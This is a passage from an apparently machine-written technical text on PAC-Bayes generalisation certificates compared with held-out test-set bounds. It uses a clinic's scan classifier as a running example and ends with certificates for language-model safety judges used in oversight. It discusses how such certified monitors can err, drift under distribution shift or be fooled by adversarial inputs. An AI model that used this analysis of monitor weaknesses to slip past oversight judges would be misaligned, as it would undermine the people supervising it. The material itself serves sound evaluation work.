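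This method improves on doubling because it counts the looseness of the PAC-Bayes bound only once. Doubling turns a gap of 4.6 percentage points between the Gibbs bound and the test risk into 9.2 points. The disagreement is a separate quantity that the developer can measure accurately. The method suits a clinic that has many new scans but few diagnoses for them. If the clinic had those diagnoses, it could count the Bayes classifier's errors directly.

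## Choosing between the bound and a held-out test set

The usual way to measure a classifier's accuracy is to count its errors on labelled examples held out from training. This also gives a guarantee of the same form as a PAC-Bayes certificate, under the same i.i.d. assumption. The held-out guarantee needs no prior or KL divergence, applies directly to a deterministic classifier, and is usually tighter, so a developer needs a good reason to prefer a PAC-Bayes bound.

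### Two test-set bounds

Suppose that the developer fixes a classifier, runs it on m new examples and counts k errors. If the true error rate is p, the number of errors has a binomial distribution. The binomial tail bound is the largest p for which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

C(m, 0)(1 − p)ᵐ + C(m, 1) p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(m, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ≥ δ.

If the true error rate were higher than the test-set bound, the probability of a test result this good would be below δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because its probability of failure is almost exactly δ unless the true error rate is very low.

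The Chernoff test bound is a looser version that is easier to compare with PAC-Bayes:

kl(k/m || p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m.

It also covers losses between 0 and 1, whereas the binomial bound requires each prediction to be either right or wrong. When there are no errors, the two bounds are equal.

If a classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 held-out examples, the binomial bound on its error rate at δ = 0.01 is 3.3% and the Chernoff bound is 3.7%. Seeger's Laplace classifier also made errors on about 2% of test digits, but its PAC-Bayes bound from 5,000 training digits was 7.6%.

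The contrast is greater for the deterministic classifier that a developer would deploy. Seeger's sparse Bayes classifier misclassified 0.84% of the test digits. Eight errors in 1,000 give a binomial bound of 1.7%, while doubling the Gibbs bound gave a bound of 13.4%.

Langford warns against the common shortcut of treating the error rate as normally distributed and adding two standard deviations. If a classifier makes no errors on 100 examples, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so this method gives an upper limit of 0%, while the binomial bound is 4.5%.

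### Comparing the methods on the same number of labels

The comparison so far is unfair to PAC-Bayes because the held-out method uses 1,000 extra labelled examples. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same total number of labelled examples. The table uses Seeger's Laplace results at the training sizes he tried and assumes that the classifier's error rate on the held-out digits equals the test risk he measured.

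| Total digits | PAC-Bayes bound, training on all | Split into training + test | Expected test errors | Binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.1% | 500 + 500 | 23 | 7.3% |
| 2,000 | 10.9% | 1,000 + 1,000 | 36 | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 7.6% | 2,000 + 3,000 | 84 | 3.6% |
| 9,000 | 7.1% | 5,000 + 4,000 | 78 | 2.5% |

These bounds are for the Gibbs classifier. The binomial bound still applies to it if the developer draws one random label per test example and counts the errors, as Foong and colleagues describe.

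The test set gives the smaller bound in every row, but the classifier it certifies is less accurate than one trained on all the data. With 5,000 digits in total, the split produces a classifier with a risk of 2.80%, while training on all of them would give 1.95%. The splits in the table hold out more digits than necessary, and a smaller test set would reduce this loss of accuracy.

To see how few test examples are enough, we can ask what size of test set would give the same budget as a PAC-Bayes bound. If the observed error rates are equal, the Chernoff bound matches the PAC-Bayes-kl bound when

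m = n ln(1/δ) / [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)].

For Seeger's Laplace classifier, 49 test digits limit the gap between observed and true error as well as 500 training digits do. The equivalent test set has 143 digits for 5,000 training digits and 157 for 9,000. For the clinic, where the KL divergence is 100 nats, it has 210 scans.

A smaller confidence parameter δ favours the PAC-Bayes bound over the test bound, because ln(1/δ) is the whole numerator of the test bound but only a small part of the PAC-Bayes numerator. For n = 5,000, lowering δ to one in a million raises the number of test digits needed to match the PAC-Bayes bound from 143 to 407.

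### Foong and colleagues' experiments with 30 to 60 examples

Holding out data hurts most when the dataset is very small. Foong and colleagues therefore asked how tight PAC-Bayes bounds and test-set bounds could be with 30 or 60 examples if they optimised everything they could.

They created each artificial task by drawing a function from a GP with an RBF kernel, a length scale of 0.7 and a variance of 1. They then drew inputs uniformly between −2 and 2 and labelled each input with the function's sign, keeping only tasks with roughly balanced classes. They estimated the true risk on a further 300 points per task that no learning algorithm had used.

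The experiments used GPs only to generate the data. The classifiers under test took the sign of a weighted sum of features, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, so the empirical Gibbs risk had the same closed-form expression as for a GP. A neural process, which is a type of neural network, computed the mean and covariance of the weights from the data set.

The team trained these networks by meta-learning, which means learning from many related tasks how to handle a new one. They used 80,000 tasks for training and 1,024 others for evaluation, with δ = 0.1. For PAC-Bayes, the training objective was the average value of the bound. The networks learned how to build the prior, the posterior and, in some versions, the form of the bound. For the test-set bounds, the objective was the error on held-out points. The team then refined the posterior for each new data set by gradient descent.

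They also varied the share of each data set used to build the prior, from 0 to 80%, and compared the resulting PAC-Bayes bound with a test-set bound for a classifier trained on the same share. In the PAC-Bayes case, the final posterior could still depend on every example.

The binomial test bound was the lowest overall, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing. With the same 40% used for the prior, Catoni's bound and a bound with a learned convex function were slightly lower than any Chernoff test bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest.

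With only 18 test points (60% of 30), small differences between formulas matter. If there are no errors, the binomial and Chernoff test bounds are both 12.0%. With one error, the binomial bound is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound would be 21.9% with no errors even if the KL divergence were zero, because ln(2√n) adds 2.1 nats to the 2.3 from the confidence term, ln(1/δ).

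Foong and colleagues' theorem on tightness helps explain the result. When the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes argument can at best give the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound. They leave open whether a different argument could produce a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial bound in this case.

However, the classifier with the lowest certified error was not the most accurate. At the 40% split, the classifiers trained for the test-set bound had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifiers. With 30 examples available, the classifiers trained for the test-set bound had learned from only 12. A developer who cares more about the errors users will experience than about the certified error could reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes classifier.

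This setting is unusually favourable for PAC-Bayes, since few developers with 30 labelled examples also have 80,000 related tasks to learn a prior from. The tasks had only one input dimension, and Foong and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to realistic data. They also cite an earlier comparison by Langford, where test-set bounds did better than PAC-Bayes on data sets of about 145 examples.

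### Keeping every example for training

The main argument for PAC-Bayes is that the developer can train on all the data. Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, explains that this matters most when a few extra examples would make a classifier much more accurate. If those examples are in the test set, the classifier will be poor. Retraining on all the data after the test doesn't solve the problem, because the test-set bound covers only the tested classifier.

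Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, measured this trade-off on language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They trained a small add-on, called an adaptor, for each judge and compressed it. Their prior gives shorter descriptions more probability, so the KL divergence depends on the length of the compressed adaptor in bits. They then compared the PAC-Bayes bound from all the data with a Chernoff bound from a held-out set of between 0.1% and 50% of the data.

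| Data set | Examples | Share held out at which the test-set bound becomes tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | About 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | About 10% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | About 1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | The two bounds stay within 3 percentage points |

With smaller held-out shares, the PAC-Bayes bound was lower by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. But 1% of Egida is only eight examples, too few for any method to certify much. At the crossover, the test sets have roughly 80, 130 and 290 examples, about the same range as the equivalent sizes for Seeger's digits. The binomial bound would favour the test set somewhat more.

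Training on all the data also doesn't guarantee a better model, because getting a low PAC-Bayes bound can reduce accuracy. On BeaverTails, the compressed adaptors with the lowest bounds had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than standard adaptors, whose PAC-Bayes bounds were 100%. A test set could have certified the more accurate models. Reeb and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they trained GPs to minimise the bound.

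The argument for using the bound is therefore strongest when labels are scarce and a good prior is available. It is weak if the developer can obtain new labels after training, since using those for a test set doesn't reduce the training data.

### Trying many models

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so a developer can compare any number of them without increasing δ. A test-set bound holds only for one classifier fixed in advance, because choosing the best of many on the same test set favours those that scored well on it by chance.

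If the developer trains all K candidates before using the test set, the union bound can again account for the choice among them. The developer computes each candidate's bound with δ/K in place of δ. The table shows the effect when the chosen classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 test examples and the total δ is 0.01.

| Candidates tested | Binomial bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 4.2% |
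| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 1.4 million | 5.7% |

The last row covers testing a classifier for every combination of two kernel parameters on Reeb and colleagues' grid. Even then, the test-set bound is lower than Seeger's 7.6%. The PAC-Bayes bound must also include a penalty for choosing a kernel.

Reusing a test set loosens the resulting bound much more when the developer changes the model in response to the results. Suppose a fixed procedure trains a classifier, tests it and uses the result to decide what to train next. The union bound then has to cover every classifier the procedure could have produced, not just those it did produce.

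How much reusing a test set loosens the bound depends on how much the developer learns from each test. If an independent tester reports only "pass" or "fail", ten rounds can lead to at most 1,023 classifiers, and 20 errors in 1,000 still give a bound of about 4.6%. If the tester reports the exact number of errors, each round has 1,001 possible results, so covering ten rounds adds about 62 nats and raises the Chernoff bound to 11.7%. If the developer also sees which examples the classifier got wrong, the number of possible sequences is far larger, and a fresh test set is the simplest solution.

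PAC-Bayes has the advantage that a developer can examine the training errors and adjust the posterior as often as necessary without adding a penalty to the bound, provided that the prior stays fixed.

Choosing the model with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound is not necessarily the best method, though. Lamb and colleagues compared nine versions of one judge, choosing either the version with the lowest bound or the one with the lowest error on a held-out 10%. Across the four data sets, the average test risks were similar, at 21.7% when choosing by the bound and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error. On Egida, choosing by the bound gave a test risk of 20.4%, while choosing by held-out error gave 16.8%.

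Lamb and colleagues report that the first method gave tighter guarantees, for example 39.4% rather than 56.8% on Egida. But they used a PAC-Bayes bound for both models. If the second model's error on the 79 or so held-out examples matched its test risk, a Chernoff bound computed from those examples would be about 33%, even after allowing for the choice among nine versions.

### What the KL term explains

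A test-set bound depends only on the number of errors and the number of test examples. Lamb and colleagues point out that two adaptors with equal held-out error get the same guarantee even if one takes a thousand times as many bits to describe. Their PAC-Bayes bounds differ for the two adaptors, and they argue that this difference shows how the complexity of an adaptation affects generalisation.

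The KL divergence in the bound is useful for diagnosing a GP classifier. A large KL divergence with a low training error suggests that the classifier fits the data only by moving far from the prior, so a better kernel might help. A test set would show the resulting errors but not this possible cause.

The bound is weaker evidence about why models generalise. Its formula includes the description length, so a longer description raises the bound whether or not it makes the model worse. In Lamb and colleagues' results on BeaverTails, the adaptors with by far the longest descriptions had the lowest test risk. An assessor who only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptable doesn't need an explanation of why the model generalises.

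### Larger gaps for neural networks

García-Pérez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks were still much weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split. One of their networks for ten-class MNIST had a PAC-Bayes bound of 33.5%, although its Gibbs classifier misclassified only 16.3% of test images. At their δ of 0.025, the standard test set of 10,000 images would give a binomial bound of about 17% on the Gibbs classifier's error. The deterministic version of the network misclassified only 9.6%.

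Their lowest bound on CIFAR-10 was 73.8%, for a network with 9,946 parameters. Since random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, this bound is not vacuous, but it would be of little use to an assessor. Two networks with more parameters had bounds of about 76%. Networks with nine or more layers give vacuous bounds unless the developer builds the prior from data.

Building the prior from part of the data gives much lower bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues left this method out because, for harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, they consider it equivalent to a train/test split. They cite earlier experiments in which the posterior barely differed from such a prior and performed no better.

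If the posterior barely moves from the prior, the developer would do better to use the rest of the data as an ordinary test set. When the KL divergence between them is zero, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the Chernoff bound with ln(2√n) added to its ln(1/δ) term. The binomial bound is lower than both, except that it equals the Chernoff bound when there are no errors. A GP developer who trains the prior on half the data can check how far the posterior has moved by computing its KL divergence from that prior.

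### Using both bounds

A developer doesn't have to choose between the PAC-Bayes bound and the test-set bound in advance. The simplest way to combine them is to compute each with half of δ and report the lower one. For 20 errors in 1,000, this raises the binomial test-set bound only from 3.3% to 3.4%, and it lets the developer report the PAC-Bayes bound if the test-set bound turns out higher. Both bounds must apply to the same classifier.

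Langford proposed combining the training and test bounds into one that can be lower than either alone. For each possible error rate p, the method computes the smallest δ at which the training bound would exclude p and the smallest δ at which the test bound would. It excludes p if the product of these two values is small enough. At an overall δ of 0.01, the product must be below about 0.0013.

Combining the two bounds helps when both provide some evidence against the same error rates. If the PAC-Bayes bound is too loose to contribute, the combined bound for 20 errors in 1,000 is 3.7%. This happens with Seeger's digits, where the PAC-Bayes bound of 7.6% provides no evidence against an error rate of 4%.

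### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction and risk control also use held-out examples, but they guarantee something different from a fixed classifier's error rate. Lamb and colleagues describe both as complementary to PAC-Bayes.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input instead of a single label. The developer scores how badly each held-out example fits its true label and uses these scores to set a threshold. With 1,000 held-out scans and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, and the set for a new scan contains every label that scores no higher. The set includes the true label with probability at least 95%, averaged over the held-out scans and the new one. A poor classifier can meet this guarantee by often returning both "disease" and "no disease". A clinic could refer patients who receive both labels to a specialist.

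Risk control is a method for choosing a setting of the system, such as how uncertain a scan must be before a radiologist reviews it. The developer lists the possible settings, tests each on held-out data and corrects for the number of tests. Suppose the clinic tries ten settings on 1,000 scans and wants at most 2% of all scans to receive a wrong label without review. At δ = 0.01, a setting passes if it produces at most seven such errors. With probability at least 99%, every setting that passes meets the 2% limit.

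| Method | What it guarantees | Where the probability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | The Gibbs risk is below the bound for every posterior | The draw of the training sample |
| Binomial test bound | A fixed classifier's error rate is below the bound | The draw of the test set |
| Conformal prediction | The label set contains the true label with a chosen probability | The draw of the held-out examples and the new example |
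| Risk control | The chosen setting keeps an error rate below a chosen limit | The draw of the held-out examples |

### A decision rule

The choice depends mainly on how many labels the developer can spare, what new ones cost, and how often the developer needs to look at the test results.

| Situation | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Several hundred labels to spare, or new labels are cheap | Binomial bound on a test set |
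| Many models, all trained before testing | Binomial bound with δ divided by the number of models |
| Repeated changes in response to test results | Fresh test set for the final model, or PAC-Bayes if new labels are too expensive |
| Fewer than about 100 labels, with a good prior from related tasks | PAC-Bayes, especially if accuracy matters more than the lowest bound |
| Fewer than about 100 labels and no good prior | Collect more labels if possible |

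In the last situation, neither method is likely to certify a low error rate. Even with no errors on 30 held-out examples, the binomial bound on the classifier's error rate is 14% at δ = 0.01.

The boundaries are approximate. Once a pilot study or a similar task has given the developer a value for the KL divergence, the formula for the equivalent test set size is a better guide. If that size is a small fraction of the available data, a test set is usually worth holding out, and an applicant to EASA will need one in any case.

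The clinic has 5,000 scans and an equivalent test set of 210, so it should hold out some of the scans. If it holds out 500 and its Bayes classifier makes five errors on them, the binomial bound is 2.6%, compared with 9.4% from doubling the Gibbs bound. If that classifier was the best of 100 that the clinic tested on the same 500 scans, the binomial bound is 3.9%.

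## Relying on the certificate once the model is in use

The certificate can mislead the clinic a year later even if the clinic has done everything correctly. The 4.7% limit comes entirely from the 5,000 training scans, so it stays the same after deployment. It may no longer hold for the classifier if the patients, the scanner or the doctors who label the scans change, even if the software does not.

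### What the 99% refers to

The confidence parameter δ limits how often the bound would fail across repeated draws of the sample, not the probability that this particular classifier's error rate exceeds the bound. If the bound fails for the one sample the clinic drew, the certificate is false from the first day of use. Otherwise it stays true as long as the scans come from the same distribution.

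Among approved classifiers, the share whose error rates exceed their certified limits can be much higher than δ, because it also depends on who applies for approval. Suppose 1,000 developers seek a certificate for an error rate below 5%, but only 20 have a classifier that good. If all 20 succeed, and 1% of the other 980 succeed by luck, the regulator approves about 30 classifiers, and about a third of them exceed their certified limits. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually loose enough to make these lucky approvals much rarer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

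A smaller δ solves the problem and raises the limit only slightly. With δ at one in a million, the clinic's limit rises from 4.7% to 4.9%, and the expected number of false approvals among the 980 falls below 0.001.

### When the source of the data changes

Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, as when a clinic's new scanner produces brighter images. In concept shift, the same input gets a different label, for example because doctors redefine the disease.

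A GP classifier gives some warning of covariate shift. If a tenth of the scans now come from a new scanner and lie many length scales from the training data, the posterior variance on those scans is close to its prior value C. The clinic can see this without labels. The Gibbs classifier predicts at random on those scans, so its overall error could be as high as 9.2%. Concept shift doesn't change the inputs or the posterior variance, so the clinic needs new labels to detect it.

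Two simple limits on the risk apply when the scans change, though each depends on a quantity that is hard to know. If a share s of the scans comes from an unfamiliar source, the model could be wrong on all of them, so the overall risk is at most (1 − s) × 4.7% + s, which is 14.2% when s is a tenth. If no kind of labelled scan has become more than c times as common as before, the risk is at most c times the old risk, which gives a limit of 9.3% for c = 2.

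### What happened to stale certificates

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage for selective predictors, which abstain unless they are confident enough. A certificate for such a system gives an upper bound on the error rate among the answers it gives. The paper's certificates come from binomial tests on held-out data, not from PAC-Bayes, but they also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old data.

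One experiment used classifiers that sort requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants. In the evaluation data, 6.25% of the requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the system's categories. When the researchers raised that share to 30% without changing the confidence threshold, precision (the share of answers that were correct) fell to 75.3%, below the study's default target of 90%.

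They then tried to repair the certificate by reweighting the old calibration data to match the new mix of requests. In a second experiment, they simulated concept shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors, then recalibrated with fresh labels.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
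| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | Fresh labels | No answers | 0% |

Reweighting worked well only with the true proportions, which developers rarely know. It cannot correct for concept shift, because the inputs look the same before and after the shift.

Monitoring was too slow to protect requests the system had already answered. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

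If the true error rate at the clinic rises to 7%, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm has only about a one in six chance of showing that the rate exceeds 4.7% when it uses 200 newly labelled scans. With 1,000 scans, the chance is 79%, but the clinic may have classified far more scans by the time it has labelled that many.

### Adding a term for the shift

Domain-adaptation bounds are meant to limit the error on new data, called the target, using labels from the old data, called the source. The PAC-Bayes version that Huang and colleagues take from earlier work by Pascal Germain and others starts with two functions drawn independently from Q. When they predict different labels, exactly one is wrong, so the Gibbs risk is half the probability that they predict different labels plus the probability that both are wrong.

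Applying this to the source and the target and subtracting gives

R_target(Q) ≤ R_source(Q) + ½ dis + λ.

Here dis is the change in the probability of disagreement and λ is the change in the probability of a joint error, both in absolute value. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first term on the right. Huang and colleagues use its square-root form, but any valid certificate for the source works.

For a GP classifier, two draws disagree at input x with probability 2a(1 − a), where a = Φ(−|μ(x)|/σ(x)). If the average of this quantity rises from 2% on the old scans to 12% on the new ones, the clinic's limit goes from 4.7% to 9.7%, plus λ. A strict certificate also needs an allowance for estimating both averages from finite samples.

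The weak point is λ, which nobody can estimate without labels from the target. Huang and colleagues describe it as capturing a mismatch in how labels arise, but it can be large even under pure covariate shift. For example, the classifier with 900 positive and 100 negative examples outputs +1 everywhere, so its error rises from 10% to 40% if the negative region grows from 10% to 40% of the population. The draws from Q still agree almost everywhere, so dis hardly changes and λ accounts for nearly the whole increase. A small disagreement term is therefore reassuring only if there is independent reason to think λ is small.

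Huang and colleagues turn a version of the bound into a training penalty for forecasting models, rather than using it as a certificate for a deployed system. They replace the exact disagreement with a related measure that suits numerical predictions. The penalty helps in forecasting because the inputs are available at once, while the true outcomes are known only after a delay. In their experiments, the penalty improved accuracy and stability under both kinds of shift.

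### Shifts within a stated distance

Another approach is to decide in advance how large a shift the certificate should cover. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) does this for controllers, algorithms that steer a physical system. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

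If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, a shift of distance ρ can raise the average loss by at most Lρ. The robust certificate adds this penalty, averaged over the posterior, to the ordinary certificate, and holds for every distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution. L depends on the controller, so training to minimise the robust bound favours controllers that react less strongly to disturbances.

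The method was tested on a simulated double integrator, a textbook model of a mass pushed by a force. The training disturbances were Gaussian with mean zero, and the test disturbances had a shifted mean, chosen to stay within the stated distance of 0.08. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the actual average cost at every sample size tested. The robust bound stayed above the actual average cost, and the controller trained with it also had a lower cost under the shift.

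This clearly shows that an ordinary certificate can fail under shift, but the test favoured the remedy because the researchers knew the shift and kept it within range, whereas an operator has to choose ρ without knowing the shift.

The same reasoning could work for a GP classifier if the shift moves inputs without changing their labels. The Gibbs error Φ(−tμ(x)/σ(x)) varies smoothly, whereas the 0–1 loss of a single function jumps at the class boundary and so has no finite L. If μ/σ changes by at most 2 per length scale, the Gibbs error changes by at most 0.8 per length scale, because the slope of Φ never exceeds 0.4. A shift that moves scans by 0.05 length scales on average then adds at most 4 percentage points, which raises the clinic's limit to 8.7%.

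### Recomputing the certificate as labels arrive

A clinic that goes on labelling scans will want to retrain its classifier and update the certificate. It can't do this freely under the ordinary theorem, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. If the clinic recomputes the bound every week and stops when it likes the result, it has many chances to draw a misleading sample.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove versions that hold at all sample sizes together, and work one out for GP classification. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size t,

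kl(R_S(Q_t) || R(Q_t)) ≤ [KL(Q_t||P) + ln(2√t̄/δ) + IL_t] / t̄.

Q_t is the posterior after t examples, and t̄ is t rounded down to a power of two. The extra term IL_t is less than 2 ln ln(2t) + 1.3, so it grows extremely slowly.

The proof replaces Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is large at one moment, with Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that certain random processes ever become large. The process used here runs backwards, from larger samples to smaller ones. Each step drops one example at random, which makes the training error noisier and so tends to increase its discrepancy from the true error. The expected value of the process is therefore largest at the smallest sample size, and one application of Ville's inequality at size n covers every size from n upwards.

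Chugg and colleagues apply this argument afresh each time the sample doubles, so that the bound covers all sample sizes without becoming too loose for large ones. They give the kth stretch a share δ/(1.645k²) of the failure probability, and these shares add up to δ. The rounding of t to t̄ comes from the doubling, and IL_t comes from the shares.

The next table shows the price for the clinic, assuming that the empirical risk stays at 1% and the KL divergence at 100 nats. (In practice the divergence would probably grow with the sample.)

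| Labelled scans | Ordinary bound, size fixed in advance | Time-uniform bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 8,000 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 8,192 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 16,000 | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Most of the loss comes from the rounding. Chugg and colleagues point out that a developer can use smaller steps than doubling, although this increases IL_t. With steps of 10%, the clinic's bound at 5,000 scans would be about 5.0%.

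Two options that loosen the bound less may be enough. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that holds for all sample sizes from a chosen n upwards, with n in place of t̄ and no extra term. If the clinic chooses n = 5,000, it keeps its original bound of 4.7% and can retrain on later scans as often as it likes, but the growing sample doesn't reduce the complexity term. It can instead fix twelve sample sizes in advance and divide δ equally among them. This adds ln 12, or 2.5 nats, and raises the bound at 5,000 scans from 4.66% to 4.72%.

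None of these bounds is guaranteed to hold if the distribution shifts, because they all assume that every scan comes from the same distribution. The kernel must also stay the same. Chugg and colleagues have a theorem for priors that change over time, but it excludes the type of process they use for GP classification. A clinic that wants a new kernel can choose it using the scans it already has, then start a new count with later scans.

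If the clinic leaves its classifier unchanged, it doesn't need any of this. The new labelled scans are then simply a test set.

### Dependent data

Repeated scans of the same patient are not independent, nor are successive readings from one sensor. In the earlier example of 500 scans stored ten times each, the correct limit was 23%, not 4.7%.

Some PAC-Bayes bounds allow dependence. They use martingale methods, which compare each loss with its expected value given everything that came before. One of Chugg and colleagues' bounds, a time-uniform form of an early result by Catoni, requires no assumption about how the examples depend on one another. At the planned sample size n, it limits the gap between the two risks to

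λ/(8n) + [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ,

where λ is a constant fixed in advance (unrelated to the λ in the domain-adaptation bound). With the best choice, about 2,045, the clinic gets a limit of 11.2%.

But this limit applies to a different quantity, the average error probability over the examples in the sample, each conditional on the earlier ones. When a scan is an exact copy of the one before, its error is already known, so the copies, which make up nine tenths of the sample, contribute only their training error, adding 0.9% to the average. If p is the error rate on new scans, the bound implies only that 0.1p + 0.9% is at most 11.2%. This limits p to 103%, which rules out no possible error rate.

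The bound still holds for dependent data but may give almost no information about future cases. Extending it to those cases requires a further assumption, such as that the conditional error rate stays the same over time. If the dependence comes from repeated scans of the same patients, keeping one scan per patient is simpler and gives a clearer guarantee.

### Wrong labels

The certificate bounds how often the classifier disagrees with the recorded labels. When those labels come from a doctor's reading rather than a biopsy, the disagreement rate may differ from the true error rate.

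The effect of label errors on the certificate depends on the kind of error. If exactly 3% of the labels are flipped at random, a limit of 4.7% on disagreement with the labels implies a true error of at most 1.8%, because the random flips account for most of the disagreement. Systematic errors can instead push the true error above the limit. If the doctors who label the data always miss one type of tumour, present in 2% of patients, the classifier can learn to miss it too. Those errors don't appear in the empirical risk, because the classifier agrees with the labels, and the true error could be as high as 6.7%.

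If the clinic doesn't know which case applies, it can add the two rates to limit the true error, since a wrong prediction must differ from the recorded label unless that label is also wrong. It would need to estimate the rate of wrong labels separately, for instance by having a panel of specialists re-read 300 randomly chosen scans. If the panel finds six wrong labels and its readings are correct, the binomial bound on the label error rate is 4.8%, and the limit on the true error becomes 9.5%, with a total failure probability of 2%.

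### Rare groups and unequal costs

If the average error rate is 4.7%, a group that makes up a share s of patients can have an error rate of up to 4.7% divided by s. The rate could therefore be as high as 47% in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 100% in a group that makes up 4.7% of them.

The clinic could compute a separate certificate for each group it cares about, using only that group's scans. However, for a group of 250 scans with a training error of 1%, a KL divergence of 100 nats gives a limit of 38%. The limit is this high because the complexity term is divided by only 250. If the classifier made three errors on 250 held-out scans from the same group, the limit would be 4.0%.

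Priye and colleagues calculated how many more labels are needed as the number of groups grows. In their example, the system's true error is 5%, and it must reach 90% precision in every group, with a 5% chance that any certificate is false. To have an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate, a single group needs 179 answered examples. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 altogether. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty needs 13,407, because the error is then much closer to the 10% limit.

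Merging similar groups reduces the number of labels needed, but the merged groups may not be meaningful to the people who rely on them. On another set of user requests, Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within 18 named scenarios of the kind that might matter to an operator. With this restriction, an average of at least six scenarios had no certified answers.

A related problem is that missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. The clinic can certify the weighted loss mentioned earlier, which counts a missed disease as 1 and a false alarm as 0.1, as long as it fixes these weights in advance. With misses on 0.2% of the training scans and false alarms on 0.8%, the average loss is 0.28%, and the certified limit is 3.1%.

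If 5% of patients have the disease, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an average loss of 5%. The certificate shows that the clinic's classifier is better than that, but the classifier could still miss 62% of the patients who have the disease without exceeding the certified bound. A clinic that cares about this miss rate should certify it directly, using patients known to have the disease.

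If missing a case of disease is worse than a false alarm, the clinic may also want to move the threshold so that the classifier reports disease even when the latent function is slightly on the healthy side of zero. Each threshold defines a different loss, so a clinic that chooses among 100 thresholds after seeing the data has to divide δ among them, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the bound's complexity term.

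### Adversarial inputs

The certificate bounds the classifier's average error over inputs that arise naturally, so it does not protect against someone who deliberately searches for a single input that the classifier gets wrong.

The Gibbs classifier's random draws make it easier to get a wrong label, because someone can submit the same input repeatedly. Even if the input's Gibbs error is only 7.9%, ten submissions have a 56% chance of producing at least one wrong label. Seeding the draws with the input gives exact repeats the same label, but slightly altered copies still get new draws.

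For the Bayes classifier, the kernel gives a simple guarantee against small alterations. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the posterior mean can differ between two inputs at distance d. For the RBF kernel, this gives

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ √(αᵀK_S α) × √C × d/ℓ.

The first factor comes from the certificate, since ½ αᵀK_S α is one of the terms in the KL divergence. If that term is 50 nats and C = 1, moving an input by a tenth of a length scale changes μ by at most 1. An attacker who can't move inputs further than that can't change the label of any scan where |μ| is above 1.

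The clinic can turn this into a certified error rate under attack by counting a held-out scan as an error unless μ has the correct sign and is more than 1 from zero. If the classifier mislabels five of 500 scans and μ is too close to zero for another 20, the count is 25 and the binomial bound is 7.7%. This is the largest share of naturally occurring scans that such an attacker could get mislabelled, assuming that a small alteration doesn't change the correct diagnosis. The bound doesn't cover larger alterations or scans that the attacker fabricates.

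In principle, the PAC-Bayes theorem also covers this case, because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including one that equals 1 if the function gives a wrong label anywhere within distance d of the input. But the empirical Gibbs risk is hard to compute for this loss, because the lowest value of a random function over a region has no simple formula like Φ(−tμ/σ).

### Certificates for language-model judges

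Researchers have also applied the theorem to models intended for oversight and control. The two applications below are to language models and controllers, not GP classifiers, and the evidence comes from public benchmarks and simulations.

Lamb and colleagues certify the safety judges from the earlier comparison with test sets. They store the trained adaptor in a small number of bits, so only finitely many adaptors are possible. A posterior concentrated on a single adaptor therefore has a finite KL divergence, and the certificate applies directly to the deterministic judge, without the doubling that a GP needs. Their most compact method stores the weights and scale of one adaptor for a model with 8 billion parameters in 80 bits, or 55 nats.

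Five judges were tested on each data set with δ = 0.05. The table gives the range across the five judges for the most compact adaptors.

| Data set | Labelled examples | Test error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
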